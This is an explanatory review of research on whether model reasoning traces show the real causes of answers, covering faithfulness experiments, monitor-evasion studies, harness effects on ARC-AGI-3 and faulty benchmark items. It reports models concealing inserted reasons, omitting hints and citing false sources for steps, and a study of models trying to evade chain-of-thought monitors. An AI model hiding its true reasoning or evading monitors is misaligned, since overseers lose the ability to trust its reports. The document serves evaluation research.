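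Some of the sentences gave an extreme reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Others gave a plausible one, that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Each model answered every question 100 times in each condition. The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item, and another model judged whether the reply gave the inserted reason as the first model's own.

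| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the usual item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the usual item, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the usual item, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Replies giving the inserted reason, extreme | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Replies giving the inserted reason, plausible | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

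The first three rows show that text in a trace can strongly influence the answer. However, the inserted sentence is an instruction, which a model may follow more readily than an ordinary step of reasoning. When Li and Goyal inserted a passage from a different problem, models still reached the correct answer about three quarters of the time. Young also cites earlier work that shortened or corrupted traces and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

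The last two rows cover what models report afterwards. The models typically gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting scientists from a variety of fields, instead of the inserted one. Hao and colleagues call this concealment, but the models may have produced a plausible explanation, as people do when they can't report the real cause. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 may also be too low, because the researchers report asking the follow-up question after all 30,000 insertions, including the many cases where the model's list still contained the item, so the question made no sense.

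In this experiment the inserted reason was visible in the trace, but the model's retrospective explanation was unreliable. If a model answers 480 on the dinner item, an evaluator shouldn't rely on asking it why.

### Correct answers with invalid steps

Evaluators often treat a correct answer as a sign of sound reasoning, and compare failed traces with successful ones on that basis. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems in which a program can check every step.

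In one iGSM problem, a salt marsh contains 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). The task is to find how many organs the marsh contains. All arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, so numbers return to 0 after 22. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 16 organs, and the marsh contains 21 × 16 = 14.

If a model adds the 21 manatees to the 18 ilea instead, the step makes no sense, but the sum is still 16 and the final answer is still 14. The checking program rejects this trace because it compares the quantities used in each step with those the problem requires. It also checks that the model has defined every quantity before using it, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the quantity the model was asked to find.

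Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch using only valid traces, on problems of up to 15 operations. They tested a model on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty, including levels harder than any it was trained on.

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces that fail only when compared with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
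| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) | 19 |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) | 200 |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) | 384 |

On problems within the training range, correct answers almost always came with a valid trace, but on the hardest problems, nearly a third came with an invalid one. About half of those invalid traces had correct arithmetic and properly defined quantities, and the mistake was apparent only when the trace was compared with the problem. Most of the others were too garbled for the program to parse.

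Models reach the right answer by accident more often here than on most test items, because there are only 23 possible answers and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. On an item like the dinner question, a wrong step is less likely to lead to the right number.

The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. One model learned from traces for different problems. It answered 81.7% of the problems in its training range correctly, although every trace it wrote was about something else. A model trained to answer without any trace scored 87.6%, so the irrelevant text evidently didn't help. In another version, the researchers scrambled the words at the start of each training trace and left the rest intact. When they scrambled 10% of the sentences, the model solved 60.1% of the 23-operation problems, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces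 and 17.7% for the one trained without traces. None of its traces passed the check, but they still contained useful, readable steps after the scrambled opening.

Training also affected whether the traces included unnecessary calculations. Earlier researchers found that models trained on iGSM computed only the quantities they needed, and took this as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem. On 15-operation problems, 40% of its traces were free of unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on minimal traces. An item writer who sees irrelevant calculations might conclude that the question confused the model, when the model had learned to include them from its training traces.

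Puduppully and colleagues draw limited conclusions from these results. They didn't measure whether a trace was a true record of the computation, and an invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally. Their models have only 124 million parameters and learned from artificial problems, so the 31.6% isn't an estimate for current reasoning models. The result does show that traces can become less reliable as problems get harder, even when nothing in the training rewards concealment. Item writers who want harder questions will be working with those harder problems.

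### Wrong answers that the text doesn't compute

Larger models can also give answers that don't follow from their traces. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, researchers gave models lists of identical items to count and read all 697 traces that led to a wrong answer. In 434 of them, a reader couldn't derive the answer from the visible text. Some described a method without doing any arithmetic, some broke off, and some contradicted the answer. In others, the model stated a number before any counting and then added checks that agreed with it.

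The researchers sorted the 697 failures by what went wrong.

| What the model did | Traces |
|---|---|
| Copied or numbered the items itself and counted its own copy | 247 |
| Checked repeatedly without settling on an answer, or never delivered the answer it found | 195 |
| Counted but made a slip, such as misjudging the last group | 151 |
| Wrote a trace unconnected to the answer | 104 |

In 125 of the 247 traces in the first row, the model stopped its own list at a round number. The stopping point evidently had little to do with the question, though a reader might blame the grouping method or a missed item. The 151 slips are closest to the errors an item writer hopes to find, but they make up only about a fifth of the failures.

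Correct answers had the same problem. The researchers estimated the longest list each model could usually count exactly. Models sometimes got longer lists right, and in 30 of 80 such cases the trace contained no actual counting. These included the case where the model stopped its tally at 93 and then correctly answered 198.

Written steps help less with counting than with most tasks. If a model writes "50" while counting identical items, nothing in the list shows which item was the fiftieth. Across 77 models tested with and without reasoning, the median change in the longest list a model could count was zero. The study therefore shows what can happen when text is a poor tool for the task, and its rates shouldn't be applied to mathematics problems. Some providers also returned summaries instead of raw traces, so when a calculation is missing, the summary may sometimes have left it out.

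In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared 192,000 traces from 18 models with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning became incoherent and they commented more on what they did and didn't know, but models' traces stayed highly coherent even when they were wrong. The signs that test developers use to spot trouble when people think aloud may therefore not work for model traces.

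The order of the steps may be more useful. Models most often started building a solution before working out what the problem involved, whereas successful attempts by both people and models began by identifying its relevant features and constraints. When the researchers told models to follow the order found in successful traces, the strongest models' accuracy on loosely defined problems rose by 9.7 percentage points, but weaker models did worse. The improvement suggests that the order in which strong models write their steps affects their answers, and an evaluator can see that order in the text.

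Asking the model to review its own trace may not help much. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined traces in which a person had confirmed a blatantly illogical step that the model presented without comment. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own 13 such traces and flagged an illogical step in all of them. The researchers took this as a sign that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions, where nobody had confirmed such a step, so it could have flagged most of the 13 without recognising the errors.

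### When a task requires written steps

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that hint experiments underestimate how informative traces are. Models could read the answers from the hints METR copied from Anthropic, so they didn't need to write about the hints. A model that has to work something out in writing can't omit that work as easily.

To test this, METR collected 199 hard mathematics problems whose answers are positive whole numbers, which makes guessing impractical. It gave each model only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, each with a clue to the answer. One clue was a software log in which the expected answer was given as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002, which comes to 4,056. METR estimated how likely each model was to solve a clue when it had to answer immediately, and counted the clue as requiring written steps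 if that probability was 1% or less.

METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B and collected 21,272 traces with clues that required written steps. Only three traces plausibly omitted both the model's steps and any mention of the clue, and METR thinks even these may be labelling errors.

This result depends on what counts as faithful. METR accepted a trace if it either showed every major step or acknowledged the clue. In its example, the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This trace passes METR's test because it shows the calculation, even though it gives a false source for it. When METR counted a trace as faithful only if it acknowledged the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even on difficult clues.

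METR also had OpenAI's o3 read traces without seeing the clues and decide whether the model had used one. It recognised 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well with clues that required no written steps, perhaps because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a real solution. A reader can therefore learn from what a trace lacks, but only if they know what a real solution involves.

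Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind did a parallel study, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), and METR reports that many of the findings are similar to its own. The DeepMind study used elicited traces, which models wrote between markers when asked, while METR used the traces of reasoning models. METR suggests that elicited text may usually be more informative because developers train models to write helpful output. It also suggests that the same training could teach models to mislead.

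The counting study also tested models on following objects through a series of swaps, where each swap is a separate line that the model can refer to. Among 13 models that could run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on multiplied the number of swaps they could follow by a median factor of 4.6, compared with 1.07 for counting.

The researchers also replaced part of the internal record of the swaps in one of these models, Gemma-4-26B, with a record from a different sequence. This often changed the model's immediate answers. When the model was allowed to reason, it went back through the written swaps and recovered the original positions in 38 of 39 cases. The written steps help determine the answer on a task like this, so a trace is much better evidence of what produced the answer than it is for counting.

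METR acknowledges that its setup was artificial. The prompts pushed the models to use the clues, and the traces in which a model used a clue came from different kinds of prompts than the other traces, which may have made o3's task easier. METR also warns that simpler behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's opinion, may leave no sign in the trace.

### Which case does an item writer face?

Item writers' hard problems often require written steps, which makes the trace more likely to report what produced the answer. If a model can't solve the dinner item without a trace, it probably used the multiplications and subtractions written there. But treating the table as a row takes no calculation, so the model can make that choice without writing down why. The models METR tested nearly always showed their calculations but didn't reliably report where these came from. A trace is therefore better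 evidence of which step failed than of which feature of the question caused the failure, and a diagnosis has to include both.

METR kept only clues that a model could solve at least 95% of the time, so its evidence also comes from tasks within the models' ability. Item writers, however, read failures on problems at or beyond a model's limit. On such problems, traces became invalid in iGSM and models' counts were no longer related to the text. None of these studies shows how often METR's result would hold for failed attempts at difficult problems.

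The quickest way to check a trace before relying on it is to hide the final answer and try to compute it from the rest of the text. This check would have discarded 434 of the 697 traces in the counting failures. The six-step dinner trace passes because following its steps gives 480.

If the model can run with reasoning turned off, the evaluator can also check how often it gives the same wrong answer without a trace. Suppose it wrongly answers 480 in 80 of 100 attempts with reasoning and in 78 of 100 without. Then the model doesn't need the written steps to make the mistake, and they may just justify an answer it was already likely to give. If it answers 480 in only 5 of the attempts without reasoning, the steps probably contribute to the error.

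With public weights, the evaluator can edit the suspicious step. In the dinner trace, the evaluator would add chairs 6 and 1 to the list of neighbouring pairs. If the model's answers then change from 480 to 432 or 72, the model is using the list. If it still answers 480, the list probably didn't produce the answer. Regenerating the step, as in *Thought Anchors*, gives similar evidence, but an edit tests one particular explanation of the error.

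These checks show whether the text mattered to the answer, but not which feature of the question led the model to write it.

### Limited access to raw traces

Most of the checks require a raw trace, and many can't be done with a closed model. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because their traces aren't public. In the counting study, five of the 122 measurements with reasoning turned on had no reasoning text, and some others had summaries.

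A summary makes the first check unreliable, because if the answer doesn't follow from the text, the model may have skipped the calculation or the provider may have removed it. An evaluator also can't edit a summary and have the model continue from it, because the model never worked from that version. An explanation in the visible answer doesn't replace the raw trace either, since the models in Young's study left out the hint most often in their visible answers.

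An item writer can still diagnose an error on an open-weight model and then give the new question to a closed one. The closed model's pass rate will show whether the question is hard for it, but not whether the model fails for the same reason. Counting how often it produces the predicted wrong answer would give some evidence of that.

Even raw traces may become less useful. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, by rewarding correct answers and the right output format, so the rewards didn't directly encourage accurate or readable reasoning. Its traces mixed languages and were hard to read. Kimi K1.5's developers also judged traces largely by whether they led to a correct answer. METR warns that future models may no longer need written steps for tasks that require them now. An item writer would then have to repeat the test with reasoning turned off for each new model, because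 it may solve without visible steps a problem that an earlier model could solve only by writing them out.

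## Whether the trouble lies in the model, the question or the test setup

The fourth premise is that the trouble in a trace comes from the model, not from the item or the harness. Often you can't tell which from the text alone. Suppose a trace on the dinner item treats the seats as a row and ends in 480. The model may have overlooked the last sentence, which describes the round table. But the question writer may have deleted that sentence by accident, or the harness may have cut off the end of the prompt. The model could write the same trace in all three cases, but only the first involves a weakness in the model that a new item could target.

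### A reading of 160 game replays

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. A player has to try out the controls, work out the rules and the goal, and carry what it learns from one level to the next. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people:

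level score = (human actions / model actions)²

The maximum score is 1, and later levels count for more. If people need 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 0.01. A model can therefore make progress and still score close to zero.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) examines 160 replays, which show a model's moves alongside its reasoning. The replays came from ARC Prize's public games. On its unpublished games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. The team downloaded the logs, wrote out a winning strategy for each game, and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy. It then looked for patterns across games and between the two models, and a person checked the findings.

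Models most often failed because they noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and then dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 knew by step 4 that one control rotated the bucket and by step 6 that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply.

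In other cases, a model won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The next level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered, which looks like fixation.

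ARC Prize concluded that the two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a confident theory that was often wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and more often stated the right one, but didn't commit to it. In a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect, then compared the game with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

The texts from these two models came from different setups, which matters to an item writer who might want to write different questions for each model. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning traces in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" designed to make it describe how it interpreted the game and what it would try next. Text elicited this way depends on the prompt. A model that has to keep explaining what kind of game it is playing may offer more guesses than it would otherwise consider.

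### What the harness left out

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives another explanation for this kind of confusion. OpenAI was puzzled that its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%, and ARC Prize's analysis prompted the company to look at some of the attempts. Like GPT-5.5 in ARC Prize's analysis, the model made little progress. It also spent a long time on each action.

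Two features of the harness helped explain this. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model lost its early moves and observations.

OpenAI built a version of the harness that kept the model's reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

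Many of the extra tokens the model used with the official harness evidently went to repeating work that the harness had thrown away. A reader who treats length as a sign of difficulty might have seen the long deliberation before each move and concluded instead that the rules were hard to infer.

OpenAI has an interest in this result, because it sells the model and recommends the same settings to its customers. It says that each change helped, but it reports a score only for both together. It also set the new limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters. OpenAI considers this difference small because most of the text consists of game grids, and its tokenizer turns each character of a grid into one token. The score of 38.3% is still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, so the two settings may not have been the only obstacle.

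The experiment doesn't show that the harness caused the failures in ARC Prize's replays, either, because OpenAI didn't report a new score for GPT-5.5. Lost reasoning could easily explain why GPT-5.5 kept returning to the question of what kind of game it was playing, but it less obviously explains why Opus 4.7 carried a wrong theory from one level to the next. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If Opus 4.7 could see its earlier reasoning and GPT-5.5 could not, that difference alone might have made Opus 4.7 seem committed and GPT-5.5 indecisive.

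ARC Prize had kept its harness simple to test the model, not the ingenuity of the people who built the software around it. An earlier test with Duke University showed why, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness made by hand for one known game but 0% on an unfamiliar game. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI by ruling out harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies' models could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

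### One model on two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize published results for a newer OpenAI model under both conditions, which it calls the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the unpublished games.

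| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

This is better evidence that the harness matters than OpenAI's experiment, because the organisation that runs the benchmark did the testing, but it doesn't show which feature mattered most. If the model wrote no private reasoning at the setting in the bottom row, there was none to preserve, so the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses.

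The table also shows that one setting can change the effect of another. Raising effort from low to maximum increases the score from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness but makes almost no difference on the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter results suggest that GPT-6 Astra can work out nearly all the games when it can use its earlier work. An evaluator who tested only the Standard harness would see the model miss more than a third of the possible score even at maximum effort, and the games would seem to require a lot of reasoning.

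But some of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble did lie in the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison between OpenAI's two models is on the Standard harness, which lacks the extra features. On that harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

Whether lost memory is a fault in the test depends on what the test is for. ARC Prize thinks a sufficiently general AI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, where choosing what to write down is part of the task. But lost memory interferes with a test meant to measure whether a model can infer rules. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them separately.

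The choice of harness also affects how much of the model's thinking a reader can see. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra recorded its position, plans and rules in compact notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The harness carries these notes forward, so they are part of what the model works from. The model performs best on the Provider Adapter, but the reasoning preserved there is hidden from ARC Prize.

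### Wrong answer keys and unclear questions

Even with a suitable harness, a model can fail because the question is ambiguous or its reference answer is wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked questions from six physics benchmarks. For four benchmarks, they reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in a separate run, with up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench and one on the others. They decided whether the fault lay in the question or its reference answer, the grader, or the model.

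| Benchmark | Failed questions | Question or reference answer at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The 98 failures come from the 202 text-only questions in HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. If the reviewers are right, at least 43% of those 202 questions are faulty, and someone reading the failed traces for weak reasoning would find a real model error in only about one question in twelve.

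The graders caused most of the failures on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use fixed rules to compare answers. In one PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grader gave no credit. A reader who trusted the score would have looked for a mistake in a correct solution.

Some of these judgements are less secure than others. Physics PhD students reviewed the cases for the four benchmarks in the table, and they saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each one, which may have influenced them. Two students reviewed 84 of the 98 HLE-Physics questions and disagreed on 24. In 13 of these, one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. A third review settled each case, but 13 is a lot compared with the final count of eight model errors. The rules also favoured blaming the benchmark, since a faulty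 question counted as a benchmark error even if the model had also reasoned badly.

After the audit, Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions and tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the other 116. Its average accuracy was 78.7%, up from 47.3% on the full set. This rise adds little evidence that the audit was right, because removing questions that a model fails raises its score whether or not the questions are faulty. If the model had scored zero on all 86, removing them would have raised its average to about 82% with no change in its other answers.

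CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about condensed matter physics, provides a fairer comparison. Experts in the field checked every question, including those the model had answered correctly, and found faults in 30. They repaired 29 and removed the other. With the same grading method, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some repairs added a missing assumption, which could also help a solver, although the reviewers tried not to simplify the physics.

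Some sets of hard questions have fewer errors. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) used models to write multiple-choice questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance. For each one, a model laid out the steps of a solution and then wrote a question that required them. Another model checked the steps and the answer.

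Experts then solved two samples of the questions, which took about 24 minutes per question. One sample was random, and the other contained questions on which Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 was marked wrong, because a strong model may appear to fail when the reference answer is wrong.

| Subject | Wrong reference answers in the random sample | Wrong reference answers among questions a strong model missed |
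|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 of 100 | 1 of 15 |
| Corporate finance | 0 of 80 | 0 of 47 |
| Personal finance | 0 of 22 | 1 of 26 |

Only two of the 88 missed questions had a wrong reference answer, compared with 86 faulty questions among the 98 failures on HLE-Physics. The physics audit also counted ambiguous questions as faulty, so the two figures measure slightly different things. Multiple-choice questions also avoid disputes over whether two formulas are equivalent. The physics audit covered only questions that a model had failed five times, while here a question counted as missed if either model got it wrong once.

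Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 had checked them. If both models had the same misconception, they would probably have put it into the reference answer and then answered the question "correctly", so that question wouldn't have been in the sample of missed questions. The random sample guards against this, and three of the five errors were found in it. Neither study's error rate necessarily applies to a new set of questions, so an item writer has to check the new questions directly.

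### How traces can expose a bad item

Traces can help find faulty questions. The strongest sign is several models reaching the same "wrong" answer by steps a reader can verify. Suppose the writer of the dinner item forgets to say whether rotated seatings count as one. The reference answer is 72, but three models answer 432, each explicitly treating the chairs as distinct. The question permits this reading, and the reasoning is sound.

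A model may also write that it lacks information. One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers three possible times, but gives no distance, speed or other data. GPT-5.6 Sol answered that the question didn't provide enough information to determine the time, while the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

An ambiguous question can make a model look indecisive. One problem in CritPt, another of the physics benchmarks, requires calculating an energy but doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and the two give values that differ by a factor of four. A careful model might switch between them several times and finish late. A reader who counted reversals could easily mistake this for underthinking, even though the model had correctly identified that the question was incomplete.

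Sometimes the reference answer is clearly impossible. An HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between stars asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). A cosine is never greater than 1, so this ratio can't be negative, but the reference answer was −√2. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct answer, 2 − √2, and the benchmark marked it wrong.

Agreement is weaker evidence when it comes from repeated attempts by one model. Another HLE-Physics question asks for the sum of certain symmetry factors in a set of physics diagrams. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves, which total 192. A reader who checked only the individual calculations might have blamed the reference answer, because the mistake is visible only when the last step is compared with the question. Different models can also share such a mistake,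 especially if they were trained on similar texts.

### Checks that separate the causes

The easiest check is to look at exactly what the model received. For the dinner item, this means opening the saved prompt and confirming that the last sentence is there. For a long game, the check covers the messages in the model's context before a particular move, including any reasoning, notes and summaries. A log of the whole game isn't enough, because it may contain earlier messages that the harness had already removed from that context.

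The next check is to have someone solve the item without seeing the reference answer or the trace. Yeadon and colleagues found that a false reference answer led models to report errors in reasoning that was sound, and it may mislead people too. The reviewers of CMT-Benchmark and CritPt had to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. If two capable people reach different answers and can each defend their own, the item needs fixing before anyone studies how a model failed it. The grader also needs testing, which can be done simply by submitting the reference answer in a different but equivalent form.

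Comparing models also helps locate the trouble. If one model fails and others solve the item under the same conditions, the item is probably sound, though the harness may still put the failing model at a disadvantage, as OpenAI argued about its own model. If all the models fail, their answers can help identify the cause. The same well-supported answer from models of different companies suggests that the reference answer is wrong, and two recurring answers suggest that the question can be read two ways. Scattered answers are more likely when the item is hard, but a harness that removes something essential could also cause them.

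To test the harness, the evaluator runs the same model on the same item in a different harness. If the pass rate rises, the original harness may have been hiding the model's ability, or the new one may have supplied part of the solution. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, completed all the levels in a harness built by Nvidia. Before concluding that Opus 5 could already play the games, an evaluator would check whether the harness included strategies for them, and would test the harness on games its designers had never seen.

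The evaluator should also change one setting at a time. OpenAI's experiment on the public games covers only two of the four combinations of its settings.

| | Oldest messages dropped | Older messages summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning discarded | 13.3% | not reported |
| Reasoning retained | not reported | 38.3% |

The missing scores would show how much each setting helps by itself. If each gave only a small gain, the model must have needed both. Running all four combinations several times would also show how much the scores vary by chance.

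A similar test could show why GPT-5.5 kept switching theories about the mirror game. An evaluator would run the model in analysis mode several times with its earlier reasoning retained and several times with that reasoning discarded, then count how often it suggested another kind of game after describing the mirror effect. If it did so much less often with its reasoning retained, the harness caused the switching. If it still moved on to Tetris and Pong even with its reasoning retained, an item writer would have more reason to write questions that require a model to commit to a theory.

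## Turning a diagnosis into a new test question

After ruling out a faulty item and an unsuitable harness, the evaluator still has to write the new question. The fifth premise is that this question can make a model fail for the same reason as the old one. That depends largely on how the evaluator words the diagnosis. A useful diagnosis is narrower than "the model miscounted", which covers thousands of questions, most of which the model can answer, but broader than "the model can't seat Ann and Ben", which covers only the dinner item. It leaves out the dinner guests but keeps whatever made the round table easy to overlook.

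### From a wrong answer to a difficulty card

In *StressEval* (May 2026), Chen and colleagues automated the whole process of turning a wrong answer into new test questions. (This is a different group from the one that measured overthinking.) They took 4,100 questions from existing collections. Each comes with a source for the answer, such as a few passages of text, a table, or a knowledge graph (a list of facts that each link two things by a named relation). GPT-5.2 gave 449 wrong answers, and the system turned these into 1,929 new questions, a little over four per wrong answer.

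A language model acting as the analyser reads the question, the source, the reference answer and GPT-5.2's answer, then writes its diagnosis on a difficulty card with two main entries. The bottleneck step is the reasoning step where GPT-5.2 failed, and the trigger is the feature of the question or source that set off the failure. In one example, a table gives the prices of two plans, one billed monthly and the other yearly, and the question asks which is cheaper per month. The bottleneck step is converting both prices to the same period, and the trigger is the mixture of billing periods.

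The system then sorts the failures into two groups. In the first, the source lacks a fact that the answer requires, and the model doesn't know it either. In the second, the source contains everything needed, but the model reasons badly. Chen and colleagues separate the two because a new item that mixes them can be trivial or unanswerable, and a wrong answer to it is hard to interpret.

When the diagnosis is missing knowledge, a model combines the old question and its answer into a single statement, such as "The maximum channel bandwidth supported by Wi-Fi 7 is 320 MHz." It keeps the source unchanged, picks another fact that the source does contain, and writes a question that requires both facts. A model that doesn't know the first fact should fail any question that builds on it.

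When the diagnosis is faulty reasoning, the system invents a new source full of made-up names and figures, so that no model can answer from memory. It then writes a reasoning skeleton, a short plan that lists the evidence the solver needs, the bottleneck operation, a brief correct solution and a trap. The trap is a distractor that leads to a plausible wrong answer if the solver skips the bottleneck operation. A model puts the question into words only after the skeleton is written.

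Finally, two language-model reviewers examine each item. One checks that the source supports the reference answer or, for a knowledge item, that the solver needs a missing fact. The other tries to solve the item, looks for contradictions, and checks that the bottleneck step and trigger are present. The system keeps only items that pass both reviews.

### What can get lost on the way

One published example starts with a table of football results and the question of how many opponents have the same number of draws as KS Flamurtari. According to the card, the typical mistake is to count the reference club itself. The new table lists ten invented clubs, and the new question is how many other opponents have the same number of draws as Thorncoil Athletic. The answer is 3, and a model that makes the same mistake will answer 4.

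The new question improves on the original by adding the word "other", which removes the doubt about whether Flamurtari should count. But that doubt may have caused the original mistake, in which case the new question no longer contains what triggered it. Another example has the same problem. Its seed question asks "which type of political system" a country has. The reference answer lists two, but the model gave only one. The new question tells the solver to list all of a country's healthcare systems. The card attributes the failure to stopping too early, but the singular wording could explain it just as well.

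This may be a general difficulty with writing test questions from a model's failures. If an ambiguity triggered the failure, a writer can't reproduce that ambiguity in a fair question.

### How closely the items follow their cards

Three annotators rated a sample of the items. The last column of the table gives the share of these items in which they found the bottleneck step and trigger that the card describes.

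| Source and kind of failure | Failures | New items | Answerable | Only one answer | Follows its card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, missing knowledge | 78 | 468 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Text, faulty reasoning | 146 | 388 | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| Graph, missing knowledge | 114 | 432 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Graph, faulty reasoning | 64 | 347 | 94% | 100% | 88% |
| Table, faulty reasoning | 47 | 294 | 100% | 98% | 96% |
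| All | 449 | 1,929 | 98.5% | 99.7% | 93.8% |

Chen and colleagues write that they sampled 50 items, but the percentages fit a sample of 50 from each row better than 50 in total. The annotators rated what the items contain but didn't check whether models that failed an item had failed at the step on the card.

The perfect scores for knowledge items are also hard to take at face value. These items count as "answerable" if the solver needs a fact the source lacks, yet in both published text examples the passage contains the answer. One asks who wrote the novel behind Orson Welles's film *The Trial*, and the passage names Franz Kafka. That question tests missing knowledge only if the model has to answer without the passage.

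To see how much each part of the system contributes, Chen and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, generated new items and tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on them.

| Version of the system | Accuracy on text items | Accuracy on graph items | Accuracy on table items | Answerable | Follows its card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 14.8% | 33.2% | 50.3% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
| No error analysis | 68.9% | 40.3% | 61.7% | 90.0% | 48.0% |
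| No reviewers | 11.7% | 43.1% | 39.2% | 92.0% | 84.0% |

(The first row gives 93.6% instead of 93.8% because it weights the five groups equally.)

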